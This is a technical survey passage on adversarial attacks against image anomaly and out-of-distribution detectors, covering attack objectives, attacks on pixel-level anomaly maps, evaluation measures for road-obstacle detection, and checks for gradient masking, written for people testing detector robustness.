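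Unlike PGD, the 30-step attack also never projects back onto a budget. It lets the perturbation grow and estimates the score at each size by interpolating between steps. With its step size of 0.0003, the largest change reaches 1/255 after about 13 steps. PGD would keep optimizing the perturbation at that size, so the paper's figures may somewhat overstate the detectors' robustness.

### Objectives for softmax, energy and distance scores

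For the MSP score, the attacker has to make the classifier confident in some class, and it doesn't matter which. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the logarithm of the top probability in terms of differences between logits:

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = \max_k \left( -\log \sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{z_l(x) - z_k(x)} \right)$$

So evasion means raising one logit relative to the rest. They illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure to give low confidence on anomalies. The classifier gave low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, but became overconfident when they maximised its confidence with changes to the photograph of at most 0.01, about 2.6 brightness levels.

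Since any class will do, the tester can run one attack per class and keep the best result. This also prevents the attack from getting stuck on whichever class leads at the start. The same method works for evading the Mahalanobis score, which uses the nearest class mean. It doesn't work for causing false alarms, because the attack must then work against all the classes at once.

To evade the detector, Chen and colleagues minimise the entropy of the classifier's output, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, as a substitute for maximising the top probability. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, which is also when the top probability is highest, but the two measures can rank other outputs differently. With ten classes, an output split evenly between two has an entropy of 0.69 and a top probability of 0.5. An output with 0.6 on one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine has an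 entropy of 1.55. The first is better by the attack's objective, although the MSP detector scores the second as more normal. Entropy also has a zero gradient when all classes are equally likely, which is the output that outlier exposure trains the classifier to give on anomalies, so the random start matters here.

To cause false alarms, the attacks push the output toward equal probabilities by minimising its cross-entropy with the uniform distribution. Using this loss instead of the top probability is useful when the classifier is so sure of a normal image that the computer rounds that probability to exactly 1. The gradient of the top probability is then zero, so an attack on it cannot start. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p_i - 1/K$, which is largest when the classifier is most confident. The ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so, apart from rounding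 effects, replacing a score with its logarithm or any other increasing function of it leaves the steps unchanged.

An attack can lower the energy score by raising all the logits equally, which has no effect on MSP. At temperature 1, the gradient of the energy score with respect to logit $z_j$ is $-p_j$, so raising any logit lowers the score, and raising the logit of the most likely class lowers it most. Suppose an anomaly has logits (2, 1, 1), which give a top probability of 0.58 and an energy score of −2.55. Raising every logit by 3 lowers the energy score to −5.55 and leaves the top probability at 0.58. Changing the logits to (2, −3, −3) instead raises the top probability to 0.99, so the image looks normal under MSP, but it also raises the energy score to −2.01, so the image looks more anomalous under that score than before. A perturbation optimised against one score may therefore be a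 poor test of another, even when both use the same network.

An attack on a distance score moves the image's features toward the nearest class mean. For the Mahalanobis score, the gradient with respect to the features is $2\,\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$, where $c$ is the class with the nearest mean, and backpropagation gives the corresponding gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack puts most weight on directions in which normal images vary little. Chen and colleagues attack the combined score of the version that uses distances from several layers. Their attack leaves out the small change that the published detector makes to each input before scoring, so it optimises a slightly different function from the one the detector uses.

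*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* compares several scores on a large vision transformer, with CIFAR-100 as normal data and 128 CIFAR-10 images as anomalies. Perturbing only the anomalies, by 1/255, lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.27 for MSP and from 0.98 to 0.41 for the Mahalanobis score. The relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, fell from 0.97 to 0.72. The paper also tested a detector built on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares the image with the names of normal and anomalous classes, and its AUROC fell from 0.95 to below 0.10. To attack a system that averages the scores of several detectors, the paper uses the gradient of the average.

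An attacker who does not know the detector can still attack the features it uses. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, assume only that the system uses a public image model without retraining it. To cause false alarms, they change a normal image so that its features point as far as possible from their original direction, and the detector flagged nearly all of these images. To evade detection, they start from random noise and move its features toward the text description of one normal class, and these images almost always passed. Noise is an easy anomaly to attack with, though, because it has no content to preserve, and they leave natural anomalous images to future work. A tester with full access should attack the detector's own score.

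### Attacking the classifier is a poor substitute

An attack on the classifier is designed to change the predicted class, which may leave the anomaly score almost unchanged. If a perturbation turns a 98% confident "cat" into a 98% confident "dog", the classifier is wrong but the MSP score is the same.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured the difference on two defences trained on CIFAR-10, OSAD and their own ATD. OSAD combines adversarial training with layers that remove noise from the features, and its original evaluation attacked only the classifier.

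| Defence | Measure | Classifier attacked | Detector attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | Classification accuracy | 0.419 | 0.777 |
| OSAD | Detection AUROC | 0.813 | 0.544 |
| ATD | Classification accuracy | 0.622 | 0.847 |
| ATD | Detection AUROC | 0.918 | 0.837 |

Without an attack, OSAD's AUROC was 0.827. The attack on its classifier barely lowered this, but an attack on the detector's own score brought it close to chance. Under the attack on the detector, OSAD still classified 77.7% of the images correctly, so many of the images that the detector ranked as anomalous would have received the right label. An attacker who needs to fool both the classifier and the detector has to include both in the objective.

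The two AUROC figures for the attack on the detector match those Azizmalayeri and colleagues report elsewhere for perturbing only normal images, so this comparison concerns false alarms. OSAD did about as badly when they perturbed only the anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.554. The ordinary classifier attack has no direct counterpart for anomalies, because they have no correct label. Sehwag and colleagues instead choose a target class for the attack. This works against detectors that rely on confidence, because they score an image as normal if the classifier confidently places it in any class. It may not work against a distance score, because a confident prediction can come from features far from every class mean.

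### Whether anomalies are easier to perturb than normal images

Sehwag and colleagues ran one of the early studies of attacks that start from OOD images. They tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. ODIN detected more than 78% of the unaltered OOD images from each dataset. At a budget of 8/255, it missed 81.6% of perturbed photographs from the internet, and at 16/255 it missed 98.7%. It detected almost all perturbed Gaussian noise on this network but almost none on another, so the outcome depended on the network as well as the detector.

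They also found that anomalies needed smaller perturbations than normal images. An attack on a normal image must overcome strong evidence for the image's own class, and an anomaly often starts without such evidence. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the average ℓ2 size of a perturbation was 5.67 when the attack started from digits and 2.12 when it started from CIFAR-10 photographs. The gap was much smaller for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with averages of 1.24 for CIFAR-10 images and 1.00 for ImageNet photographs. These attacks did not target an OOD detector. They had to make the network predict a randomly chosen class and get past feature squeezing, which flags adversarial inputs by comparing the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies.

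In their tests on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack's success depended heavily on the starting images and the target class. With a budget of 8/255, the attack reached a random target class for 22.9% of normal images, 44.9% of ImageNet photographs and 87.9% of Gaussian noise images, but for only 5.1% of handwritten digits. When the target was the class that the classifier considered least likely, the attack succeeded about equally often on normal images (5.1%) and ImageNet photographs (4.9%).

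Later results from Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that whether the anomalies or the normal images are easier to attack depends on the score. They tested six models with both MSP and the Mahalanobis score, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, always at 8/255. With MSP, perturbing the anomalies lowered the AUROC more than perturbing the normal images in all 12 comparisons. With the Mahalanobis score, the opposite was true in all 12. The gap was sometimes tiny, but it was large for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, whose AUROC with MSP was 0.17 when they attacked the anomalies and 0.45 when they attacked the normal images.

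This result probably comes from the shapes of the two scores. To evade MSP, the attack only has to give one class a high probability, but to cause a false alarm it has to lower the leading class's probability without letting another class take over. With a distance score, the attack can cause a false alarm by pushing the features away from the class means in any direction and without limit, but to evade detection it has to bring them close to one particular mean. These experiments compare the damage at a fixed budget, not the smallest budget that succeeds, so they do not repeat the 2019 measurement. Still, given these results, it is unsafe to assume that anomalies are always the easier target.

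## Attacking the score of a region within an image

To hide the crate in the lane, an attacker has to lower the anomaly scores of all its pixels, or of enough of them that the rule for grouping flagged pixels no longer finds an object. A crate that covers 0.5% of a 2048 × 1024 street scene has about 10,500 pixels, so a single perturbation may have to lower up to about 10,500 scores instead of one.

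### Many scores, one perturbation

Let $A$ be the set of pixels that show the anomaly and $s_a(x)$ the score at pixel $a$. The simplest objective is the sum of these scores. If only one pixel mattered, a small ℓ∞ budget ε could lower its score by roughly $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x s_a\|_1$, as in an attack on a whole-image score. A perturbation shared by all the pixels lowers the sum by roughly the left-hand side of

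$$\varepsilon \Big\| \sum_{a \in A} \nabla_x s_a \Big\|_1 \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_{a \in A} \| \nabla_x s_a \|_1$$

The right-hand side is what the attacker would get by choosing a new perturbation for each pixel. The two sides are equal only if no value in the image raises one score while lowering another. Suppose two scores depend on two image values, with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Attacking the scores separately lowers each by 2ε, for a total of 4ε. When they are attacked together, the gradients add up to (2, 0) and the total fall is only 2ε, because any change to the second value that lowers one score raises the other equally.

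The scores of pixels that are far apart depend mostly on different parts of the image, so changing one interferes less with changing the other. But many segmentation networks compute the output at each pixel from a wide area around it. The scores of a crate on a road then depend partly on the road, and an attacker who may change the road has more pixel values to adjust. A change to the crate can also raise the scores of the road beside it and trigger an alarm there.

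### Objectives that hide an object and objectives that invert the map

Lowering the total score does not guarantee that the object is hidden from the detector. Suppose the detector flags any pixel that scores above 0.5, and the attacker controls one quantity $t$ between 0 and 1. One pixel scores $0.7 - 0.4t$ and another $0.42 + 0.1t$. Minimising the sum leads to $t = 1$, where the scores are 0.3 and 0.52, so the detector now flags the second pixel, which it did not flag before the attack. Any $t$ between 0.5 and 0.8 would have kept both scores below the threshold.

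An objective that stops rewarding the attack once a pixel is safely below the threshold $\tau$ avoids this:

$$L(\delta) = \sum_{a \in A} \max\big(0,\; s_a(x + M \odot \delta) - \tau + m\big)$$

Here $M$ is the mask of values the attacker may change and $m$ is a small safety margin. With $m = 0.02$, the attack in the example can stop at $t = 0.55$, where the scores are 0.48 and 0.475. If a flagged area beside the crate would also make the car brake, the tester should add the same sum over the normal pixels to keep their scores below the threshold.

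Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, use a different objective, which covers the whole anomaly map. Give each normal pixel a label $Y_{ij} = +1$ and each anomalous pixel $Y_{ij} = -1$. The attack raises the map $\mathcal{M}$ wherever the label is positive and lowers it wherever the label is negative:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} Y_{ij}\, \mathcal{M}_{ij}(x^{t})\Big)\Big)$$

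The paper prints $Y$ outside the sign function, but the labels have to go inside the gradient. A literal implementation could be a much weaker attack. Suppose that brightening one road pixel raises the road's scores by 1 in total and the crate's by 3. The weighted sum changes by 1 − 3 = −2, so the attack should darken the pixel. A literal implementation takes the sign of the unweighted total, +4, and multiplies it by the road pixel's label, +1. It therefore brightens the pixel, which makes the crate easier to detect.

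Even a correct implementation of this objective inverts the map instead of hiding the anomaly. The detector in *PatchGuard* scores 256 image patches and averages the five highest scores to get the image's score. Suppose a defect covers ten patches that score 0.9 and the other 246 score 0.1, so the image scores 0.9. An attack that inverts the map gives the defect 0.1 and everything else 0.9, so the image still scores 0.9. If the attack instead lowers the defect's scores to 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the image scores 0.1 and passes as normal.

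Nafez and colleagues describe this second attack in an appendix. For an anomalous image, it makes the anomalous pixels look normal and preserves the others, so that the map resembles a normal image's. For a normal image, it still makes every pixel look anomalous. They say their detector withstands the attack but give no figures. They also argue that averaging the top scores makes the best attack on detection match the best attack on localisation. The example above shows that the two can differ for anomalous images, although they match for normal ones, where both raise every score.

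The attacker may not need to hide every pixel. Suppose the system ignores flagged groups of fewer than 500 pixels. The attacker could then hide only a grid of lines one pixel wide, which cover about 9% of the crate and divide the rest into squares of 20 × 20 pixels. Each square is a group of 400 pixels, so the system ignores it. Many anomaly maps are probably too smooth for lines that thin, so a real attack would have to hide more of the crate. The tester should still apply the system's own grouping rule to decide whether an attack has succeeded.

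### Attacks on undefended inspection detectors

PatchGuard is a defence, but Nafez and colleagues also attacked undefended detectors. They used PGD with 1,000 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on eight datasets. Six contain images of manufactured products, metal parts, fabrics or textures. The best known, MVTec AD, has more than 5,000 images in fifteen categories, with defects such as scratches and dents. The other two datasets are medical. Head-CT has 200 scan slices, half showing a haemorrhage, and BraTS2021 has MRI scans of brain tumours.

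PatchCore compares image features with a stored bank of normal ones. On MVTec AD, the attack reduced its image-level AUROC from 0.991 to 0.039. SimpleNet learns to separate normal features from artificially disturbed ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.023. The table shows the seven undefended detectors with results for both detection (ranking images) and localisation (ranking pixels), before and after the attack.

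| Detector | Detection, MVTec AD | Detection, mean of eight datasets | Localisation, MVTec AD | Localisation, mean of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.991 → 0.039 | 0.910 → 0.042 | 0.981 → 0.042 | 0.957 → 0.043 |
| SimpleNet | 0.996 → 0.023 | 0.938 → 0.040 | 0.981 → 0.068 | 0.959 → 0.045 |
| ReContrast | 0.995 → 0.000 | 0.939 → 0.043 | 0.984 → 0.048 | 0.959 → 0.067 |
| DRAEM | 0.980 → 0.051 | 0.867 → 0.046 | 0.973 → 0.039 | 0.910 → 0.056 |
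| GLASS | 0.999 → 0.067 | 0.981 → 0.074 | 0.993 → 0.081 | 0.972 → 0.071 |
| GLAD | 0.993 → 0.118 | 0.972 → 0.108 | 0.987 → 0.153 | 0.972 → 0.136 |
| GeneralAD | 0.992 → 0.137 | 0.955 → 0.126 | 0.977 → 0.123 | 0.970 → 0.126 |

Three more detectors, tested only for localisation, had average AUROCs between 0.039 and 0.080 after the attack. No undefended detector kept an AUROC above 0.163 for detection or 0.183 for localisation on any of the eight datasets.

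The attack perturbed normal images as well as anomalous ones, so these figures are not evasion rates. Suppose a detector gives normal images scores of up to 0.3 and anomalies scores of at least 0.7, with a threshold of 0.4. An attack that raises every normal image's score above every anomaly's, but leaves the anomalies' scores unchanged, brings the AUROC to 0. The evasion rate is also 0 because every anomaly still raises an alarm, and the only damage is false alarms on normal images. The published figures do not show how much of the fall in AUROC came from perturbing normal images and how much from perturbing anomalous ones.

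PatchCore's localisation score of 0.042 means that a random normal pixel outscored a random defective one in about 96% of pairs. In such a map, the defect appears as a patch of low scores surrounded by high ones. A system with a fixed threshold might well raise an alarm, but it would point to the wrong place.

The budget is also large for this kind of image: four times the 2/255 that Cao and colleagues used, and enough to erase a flat defect that differs from its surroundings by up to 16 brightness levels. Some of the missed defects may therefore have been erased from the image. Even so, an AUROC this close to 0 for every undefended detector on every dataset shows that their scores offer no protection against an attacker with full access and this budget. The evasion rate at smaller budgets, with normal images left unchanged, has to be measured separately.

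### Pixels that are already fooled

People who attack ordinary segmentation networks have worked on the problem of many outputs for longer. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) explain why the usual attack, which maximises the cross-entropy loss summed over all pixels, wastes much of its effort on pixels it has already fooled. If the network gives a pixel's correct class the probability $p_y$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is $p_y - 1$. A pixel that the network still labels correctly with a probability of 0.9 therefore contributes a derivative of size 0.1. A fooled pixel whose correct class has a probability of 0.01 contributes 0.99, about ten times as much, although the attack has nothing left to gain from it.

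Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) uses three losses that correct this in different ways:

- The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label. Unlike cross-entropy it has an upper limit, and its gradient fades as a pixel becomes badly misclassified.
- Masked cross-entropy drops each pixel from the sum as soon as the network mislabels it.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also weights each pixel by the inverse of its class's pixel count in the training data, so that rare classes matter as much as common ones.

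Masking can make the attack go back and forth between pixels, because a pixel that has dropped out can return to its correct label while the attack is working on others. The safety margin in the evasion objective above is meant to reduce this.

SEA runs 300 iterations for each loss and keeps the worst result for the network. In each run, the first 90 iterations use twice the budget, the next 90 use one and a half times the budget, and the last 120 use the actual budget. SEA projects the image onto the smaller range whenever the budget shrinks. Croce and colleagues found that attacks at the actual budget sometimes got stuck, and that starting from a larger budget almost always helped more than extra iterations or random restarts.

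SEA was compared with two earlier attacks, CosPGD and SegPGD, on an adversarially trained network for PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. Without an attack, the network labelled 92.7% of pixels correctly. At a budget of 4/255, the three attacks left almost the same accuracy, between 88.6% and 89.0%. At 12/255, CosPGD left 56.6%, SegPGD 45.3% and SEA 28.1%. SEA uses three times as many iterations as either earlier attack, but masked cross-entropy alone, with the same 300 iterations as the earlier attacks, lowered accuracy to 31.5%. A weak attack can therefore match a stronger one at a small budget but lead to an overestimate of the network's robustness at a larger one.

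The same waste can occur in an attack on an anomaly map, depending on the score. With the energy score, a pixel's gradient with respect to its logits does not fade once the pixel looks normal, so pixels that already evade detection keep influencing the perturbation. With the squared Mahalanobis distance, the gradient shrinks as the features approach a class mean, so the most anomalous pixels dominate the sum and the attack may neglect many that are only slightly above the threshold. Dropping pixels that are safely below the threshold removes their influence, but does not stop the most anomalous pixels from dominating. A tester could also minimise a smooth count of the pixels above the threshold, such as a sum of sigmoid functions of $s_a - \tau$, but this has almost no gradient for pixels far above the threshold, so it tends to leave the hardest ones above it. It seems best to run several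 of these objectives and keep the most successful result.

Nafez and colleagues adapted SEA to the patch scores of their defended detector. On the four datasets they tested, the adapted attack lowered the localisation AUROC by 0.011 to 0.025 more than PGD with 1,000 steps did. This difference is small, but it was measured on one adversarially trained detector, and the difference might be larger on another.

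### Several different attacks

Two studies from the University of Szeged show how misleading it can be to test a model with only one attack. The earlier study, *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023), uses attacks on the features that the network computes before it assigns labels. One of these attacks pushes the features in a random direction, and another combines that aim with the ordinary loss on the labels. Halmosi and Jelasity report that these attacks were crucial in showing that DDC-AT, a defence other researchers had presented as robust, is not robust at all.

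A perturbation of at most 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed the labels that an undefended network assigned to 99.18% of the pixels in one Cityscapes image. That is 0.28 of one brightness level, so rounding the image to whole levels would remove it. An attacker who has to supply an ordinary image file would therefore need a somewhat larger change.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks at 8/255 on each image and kept the most successful. Four of the ten came from an earlier version of SEA. One network trained with DDC-AT scored 49.6% on clean Cityscapes images, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. An older attack called DAG, with a small step size, lowered the score only to 45.3%, so a tester using that attack alone would have called the network robust. Another attack in the set lowered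 the score to 0.64%, and using the most successful attack for each image lowered it to 0.02%.

No single attack was always best. A method based on the angle between the network's output and the correct labels tended to do best on undefended networks, while SEA's losses did better on more robust ones. On one of these more robust networks, the best single attack left 17.2% and the combination left 15.9%.

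When an image given to an anomaly detector contains several anomalies, and hiding any one of them would cause harm, the tester should attack each in its own run. An attack on all of them together has to hide every anomaly with the same perturbation, so it can understate the risk of any one being hidden.

### Changing one area to alter another

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, measured how far the influence of context reaches. They use one mask for the pixels that the attacker may change and another for the pixels whose labels should change. In an indirect attack, the masks do not overlap. The objective has one term that pushes the pixels in the second mask toward a new label and another that preserves all other labels. Because the second term can outweigh the first, Nakka and Salzmann ignore pixels that already have the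 desired label with a confidence of at least 0.3.

The main test used 150 Cityscapes scenes in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the image, scaled to 1024 × 512 pixels. The attack changed only static areas, such as road and buildings, to make the network label each vehicle as the nearest background class. The table gives the share of vehicle pixels that took the desired label when the attack had to stay a minimum distance from every vehicle or other moving object. The attack stopped once it succeeded on 90% of the pixels, so 90% is the highest possible value.

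| Network | No gap | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN is the oldest of the five networks and uses the least context. It was vulnerable only to perturbations immediately around the vehicles, while the attack on PSANet still changed the predicted labels of almost half of the vehicle pixels from 150 pixels away. Nakka and Salzmann attribute this difference to the wide context that makes the newer networks more accurate. In another test, the attack selected the most sensitive blocks and was limited to 5% of the static area. It succeeded on 44% of the vehicle pixels with PSANet and on 1% with FCN.

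One weakness of the comparison is that the attacks used the same step size on every network, not the same fixed budget. In a related experiment in which the attack could change all static areas, the largest change to any value ranged from 0.02 for PSANet to 0.07 for FCN, or about 5 to 18 brightness levels. FCN withstood the attack better despite receiving larger changes, so the difference in size probably does not explain its advantage. Another weakness is that all five networks date from 2019 or earlier, so the distances may not apply to current ones.

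The results mean that protecting the crate's own pixels with a mask does not make an anomaly test easy, because changes to the road alone may hide the crate if the detector uses wide context. If the attacker could plausibly alter the road, the tester should run a separate attack that changes only the road's pixels and report the distance from the crate at which the attack stops working.

An attack can change a pixel's label without lowering its anomaly score. Nakka and Salzmann also computed Mahalanobis distances at every pixel, from several layers, and trained a small classifier on them to recognise fooled pixels. Against their indirect attacks, the classifier reached a pixel-level AUROC between 0.82 and 0.94, even though the attacks had not altered the fooled pixels. Those attacks aimed only to change labels and did not try to keep the distances low, so their success is weak evidence that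 an attack could evade a detector that uses such distances as its anomaly score.

### What to measure for each region

If a detector misses the crate completely and handles the rest of the scene correctly, 99.5% of the pixels are still right. Pooling pixels over a whole test set can obscure missed small objects in the same way. Suppose the set contains one obstacle of 100,000 pixels and ten of 1,000 each. If an attack hides all ten small obstacles and leaves the large one untouched, the detector misses ten of the eleven obstacles but still detects 91% of the anomalous pixels. Even if every hidden pixel scores below every normal pixel, the pixel-level AUROC is 0.91.

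Halmosi and colleagues found this effect in robust segmentation networks. They measured the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels correctly assigned to a class divided by the number that either belong to the class or receive its label. Researchers usually pool each class's pixels over all images before dividing. Halmosi and colleagues also computed the IoU within each image and then averaged the results (the image-wise IoU), so that a small object alone in its image counts as much as a large one. With the background excluded, attacks reduced the share of pixels that one of the most robust networks on PASCAL VOC classified correctly from 88.5% to 55.5%, and its image-wise IoU from 43.5% to 7.5%. In one example, the attacks removed small birds completely from the segmentation but left much of a large bird.

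Background pixels can also hide failures. They make up 74% of the pixels in that dataset's validation images. Under attack, one adversarially trained network had a pixel accuracy of 46.2% over the whole image but only 9.1% on the foreground. The imbalance is even greater in a road scene, where an obstacle may cover less than 1% of the image.

Some road-obstacle benchmarks already score whole objects. Shoeb and colleagues describe a version of IoU for each connected obstacle $k$:

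$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus \mathcal{A}(k)|}$$

Here $\hat{K}(k)$ is the union of all flagged groups that touch the obstacle, and $\mathcal{A}(k)$ contains the pixels of all other obstacles, so one group covering two neighbouring obstacles does not count against either. An obstacle counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold. A flagged group counts as a false alarm if too small a share of it lies on real obstacles. The benchmark combines these counts into an F1 score, which balances missed obstacles against false alarms, and averages it over several thresholds.

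Methods can rank differently by pixel and by object even without an attack. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle benchmark, the method with the best pixel-level area under the precision-recall curve (95.1%) has an object-level F1 of 57.4%. The method with the best F1 (78.4%) has a slightly smaller area (92.0%).

Under attack, sIoU can be low because the detector missed the obstacle or because it also flagged too much of the area around it. If the detector flags the whole crate plus nine times as many road pixels around it, the sIoU is 0.1 and the crate may count as missed, even though the car would still receive an alarm in the right place. A tester interested in evasion should therefore also report coverage, the share of the obstacle's pixels that score above the threshold.

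A threshold that flags 5% of normal pixels, following the usual convention for whole images, would flag about 105,000 pixels in a 2048 × 1024 scene, ten times the area of the crate. It makes more sense to choose the threshold and the grouping rule together, on unaltered normal scenes, so that the system produces an acceptable number of false objects per image or per hour of driving. Both then stay fixed during the attack.

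These considerations lead to a small set of measures:

| Measure | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Object evasion rate: of the anomalies found before the attack, the share missed after it | Counts every object once, whatever its size |
| Coverage of each object before and after the attack, including the lowest values | Shows partial losses that a yes-or-no count hides |
| Evasion rate by object size | Reveals whether small objects disappear first |
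| New false objects per image | Separates a hidden anomaly from a flooded map |
| Pixel-level AUROC and average precision | Allow comparison with published results |

The report should state what counts as finding an anomalous object, for example a group of flagged pixels that covers at least 20% of the object and is large enough to pass the system's size limit. The evasion rate should include only objects that the detector found before the attack. Otherwise, objects that a poor detector already missed would be counted as successful evasions.

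### The state of evidence on road scenes

The strongest measurements of attacks on anomaly maps, by Nafez and colleagues, used industrial and medical images. Croce and colleagues, Halmosi and colleagues, and Nakka and Salzmann measured attacks on ordinary segmentation, partly on street scenes but always with known classes. None of these researchers attacked the anomaly scores of the methods evaluated on road benchmarks such as SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes.

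If a detector takes the MSP score from an undefended segmentation network, attacks that work on known classes seem likely to work on unknown objects too. In one illustration, Croce and colleagues completely changed the output of a normally trained network at a budget of 2/255, with "grass" or "sky" as the target label for the whole image. An attack that makes the network confident that a crate is road also gives the crate a normal MSP score. Such detectors would probably also fail against an attack on the score itself.

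The evidence from factories and hospitals applies less directly to the leading road methods. Of the methods that Shoeb and colleagues list for SegmentMeIfYouCan, the five with the largest area under the precision-recall curve all train on examples of anomalies. Four of them use Mask2Former, which predicts whole regions instead of labelling each pixel separately. Their scores may give an attacker different gradients. The factory and hospital results don't provide an evasion rate for these methods, the budget at which obstacles begin to disappear, or the effect of an obstacle's size and distance.

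A direct test would not take an especially large amount of computation. The SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle test set has 327 images with 388 obstacles, so three attacks of 300 iterations on each image would take about 294,000 gradient computations per method. The larger LostAndFound-NoKnown set, with 1,043 images and 1,709 obstacles, would take about 939,000 and allow a finer breakdown by obstacle size. However, it covers only seven categories of obstacle, while the smaller set has 31 distinct obstacles.

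## Checking that the attack is strong enough

When an attack fails to hide an anomaly from the detector, either no perturbation within the budget would hide it, or the attack missed one that would. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so a weak attack can make a fragile detector look robust.

PGD follows the gradient of the anomaly score, and some defences make that gradient useless without making the detector any harder to evade. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a detector rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before it computes the score. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD leaves the image unchanged, and the AUROC is the same with or without the attack. But an attacker who raises a value from 118 to 121 changes its rounded value from 112 to 128. With a budget of 8 levels, the attacker can shift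 some of the network's inputs by 16, so the rounding may have made evasion easier.

Masking is rarely this complete. Random noise, a saturated softmax or a search for the nearest stored example can each still leave a gradient, but one that often points the wrong way. The first check below takes the least work.

### More steps, more starts and larger budgets

The tester can run the same attack for more steps and plot the anomaly score against the step count. If the attack works, the score falls quickly and then levels off, and doubling the number of steps barely changes the evasion rate. The rounding detector's curve is flat from the first step, and the result is the same after 10 steps as after 1,000. A flat curve is therefore good evidence that the attack is strong enough only if the score fell first.

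It is also a bad sign if a single large step evades the detector more often than many small ones. An attack with many steps can reach every image that the single step can, so its gradients must be pointing it in the wrong direction.

Restarting the attack from several random points shows whether the result depends on where it starts. If each random start has a 20% chance of hiding a particular anomaly from the detector, ten independent starts have an 89% chance of hiding it at least once. If the evasion rate keeps rising as the tester adds restarts, the detector's score has many local optima where the attack gets stuck, and the current figure is too low.

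The next check is to raise the budget until detection collapses. An AUROC that rises with the budget on a fixed model, as ALOE's seemed to, means the attack missed something. The budget at which collapse must occur depends on which images the attacker changes:

- With a budget of 128 levels, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. If the attack perturbs both normal images and anomalies, the AUROC should then be 0.5 or lower.
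- With the full 255 levels, the attacker can replace any anomaly with a normal image that the detector accepts, so the evasion rate should be 100%.

Robustness at very large budgets has little practical importance, but testing there helps check the attack. If a detector still seems to work at these budgets, the attack is broken. The step size has to grow with the budget, because 40 steps of 0.2 levels can't change a pixel value by more than 8 levels.

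### Attacks that do without the detector's gradient

If the gradient is suspect, the tester can use an attack that doesn't need it. One kind transfers perturbations from another model, for instance from a copy of the detector with the defence removed. Another kind only queries the score. It can try random changes and keep those that lower the score, or it can estimate the slope along a random direction $u$ from two queries:

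$$\frac{s(x+hu) - s(x-hu)}{2h}$$

The slope estimate depends on the distance $h$. With the rounding detector, the estimate would usually be zero if $h$ were a tenth of a level, while an $h$ of several levels would show how the score changes once values cross a rounding boundary. Estimating the slope for each value separately takes 6,144 queries per step for a CIFAR-10 image and about 12.6 million for a full Cityscapes scene, so attacks on large images have to change many values at once.

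If a query or transfer attack beats the gradient attack at the same perturbation budget, despite using less information, that is a sign of gradient masking. If neither beats it, that is much weaker evidence against masking, because the query attack may have run out of queries and the transfer attack may have used a model too different from the one being tested.

### Attacking through every part of the defence

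An adaptive attack accounts for every operation between the input image and the detector's decision, such as resizing, added noise, feature cleaning and the final combination of scores. The tester lists these operations and makes sure the attack's gradient passes through each one. Two techniques handle operations that block the gradient or make it noisy.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles operations that have no useful derivative. The attack runs the real operation when it computes the score, but uses the derivative of a similar, smooth operation when it computes the gradient. For the rounding detector, the natural substitute is the identity function, which leaves each value unchanged. The gradient then passes through the rounding step to the image, and PGD can start changing the image.

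Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the detector draws random numbers $r$ each time it scores an image, a perturbation that suits one draw may not suit the next. EOT lowers the average score over draws, and estimates the gradient from $n$ of them:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[s(x; r)] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x\, s(x; r_i)$$

The number of draws averaged for each gradient, $n$, can decide whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. One draw then gives the correct sign 58% of the time, the average of ten draws 74% and the average of 100 draws 98%. Taking more steps with fresh draws also averages out some of the noise. The tester should score each finished image several times with new draws, since an image that evaded the detector once may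 have done so by chance.

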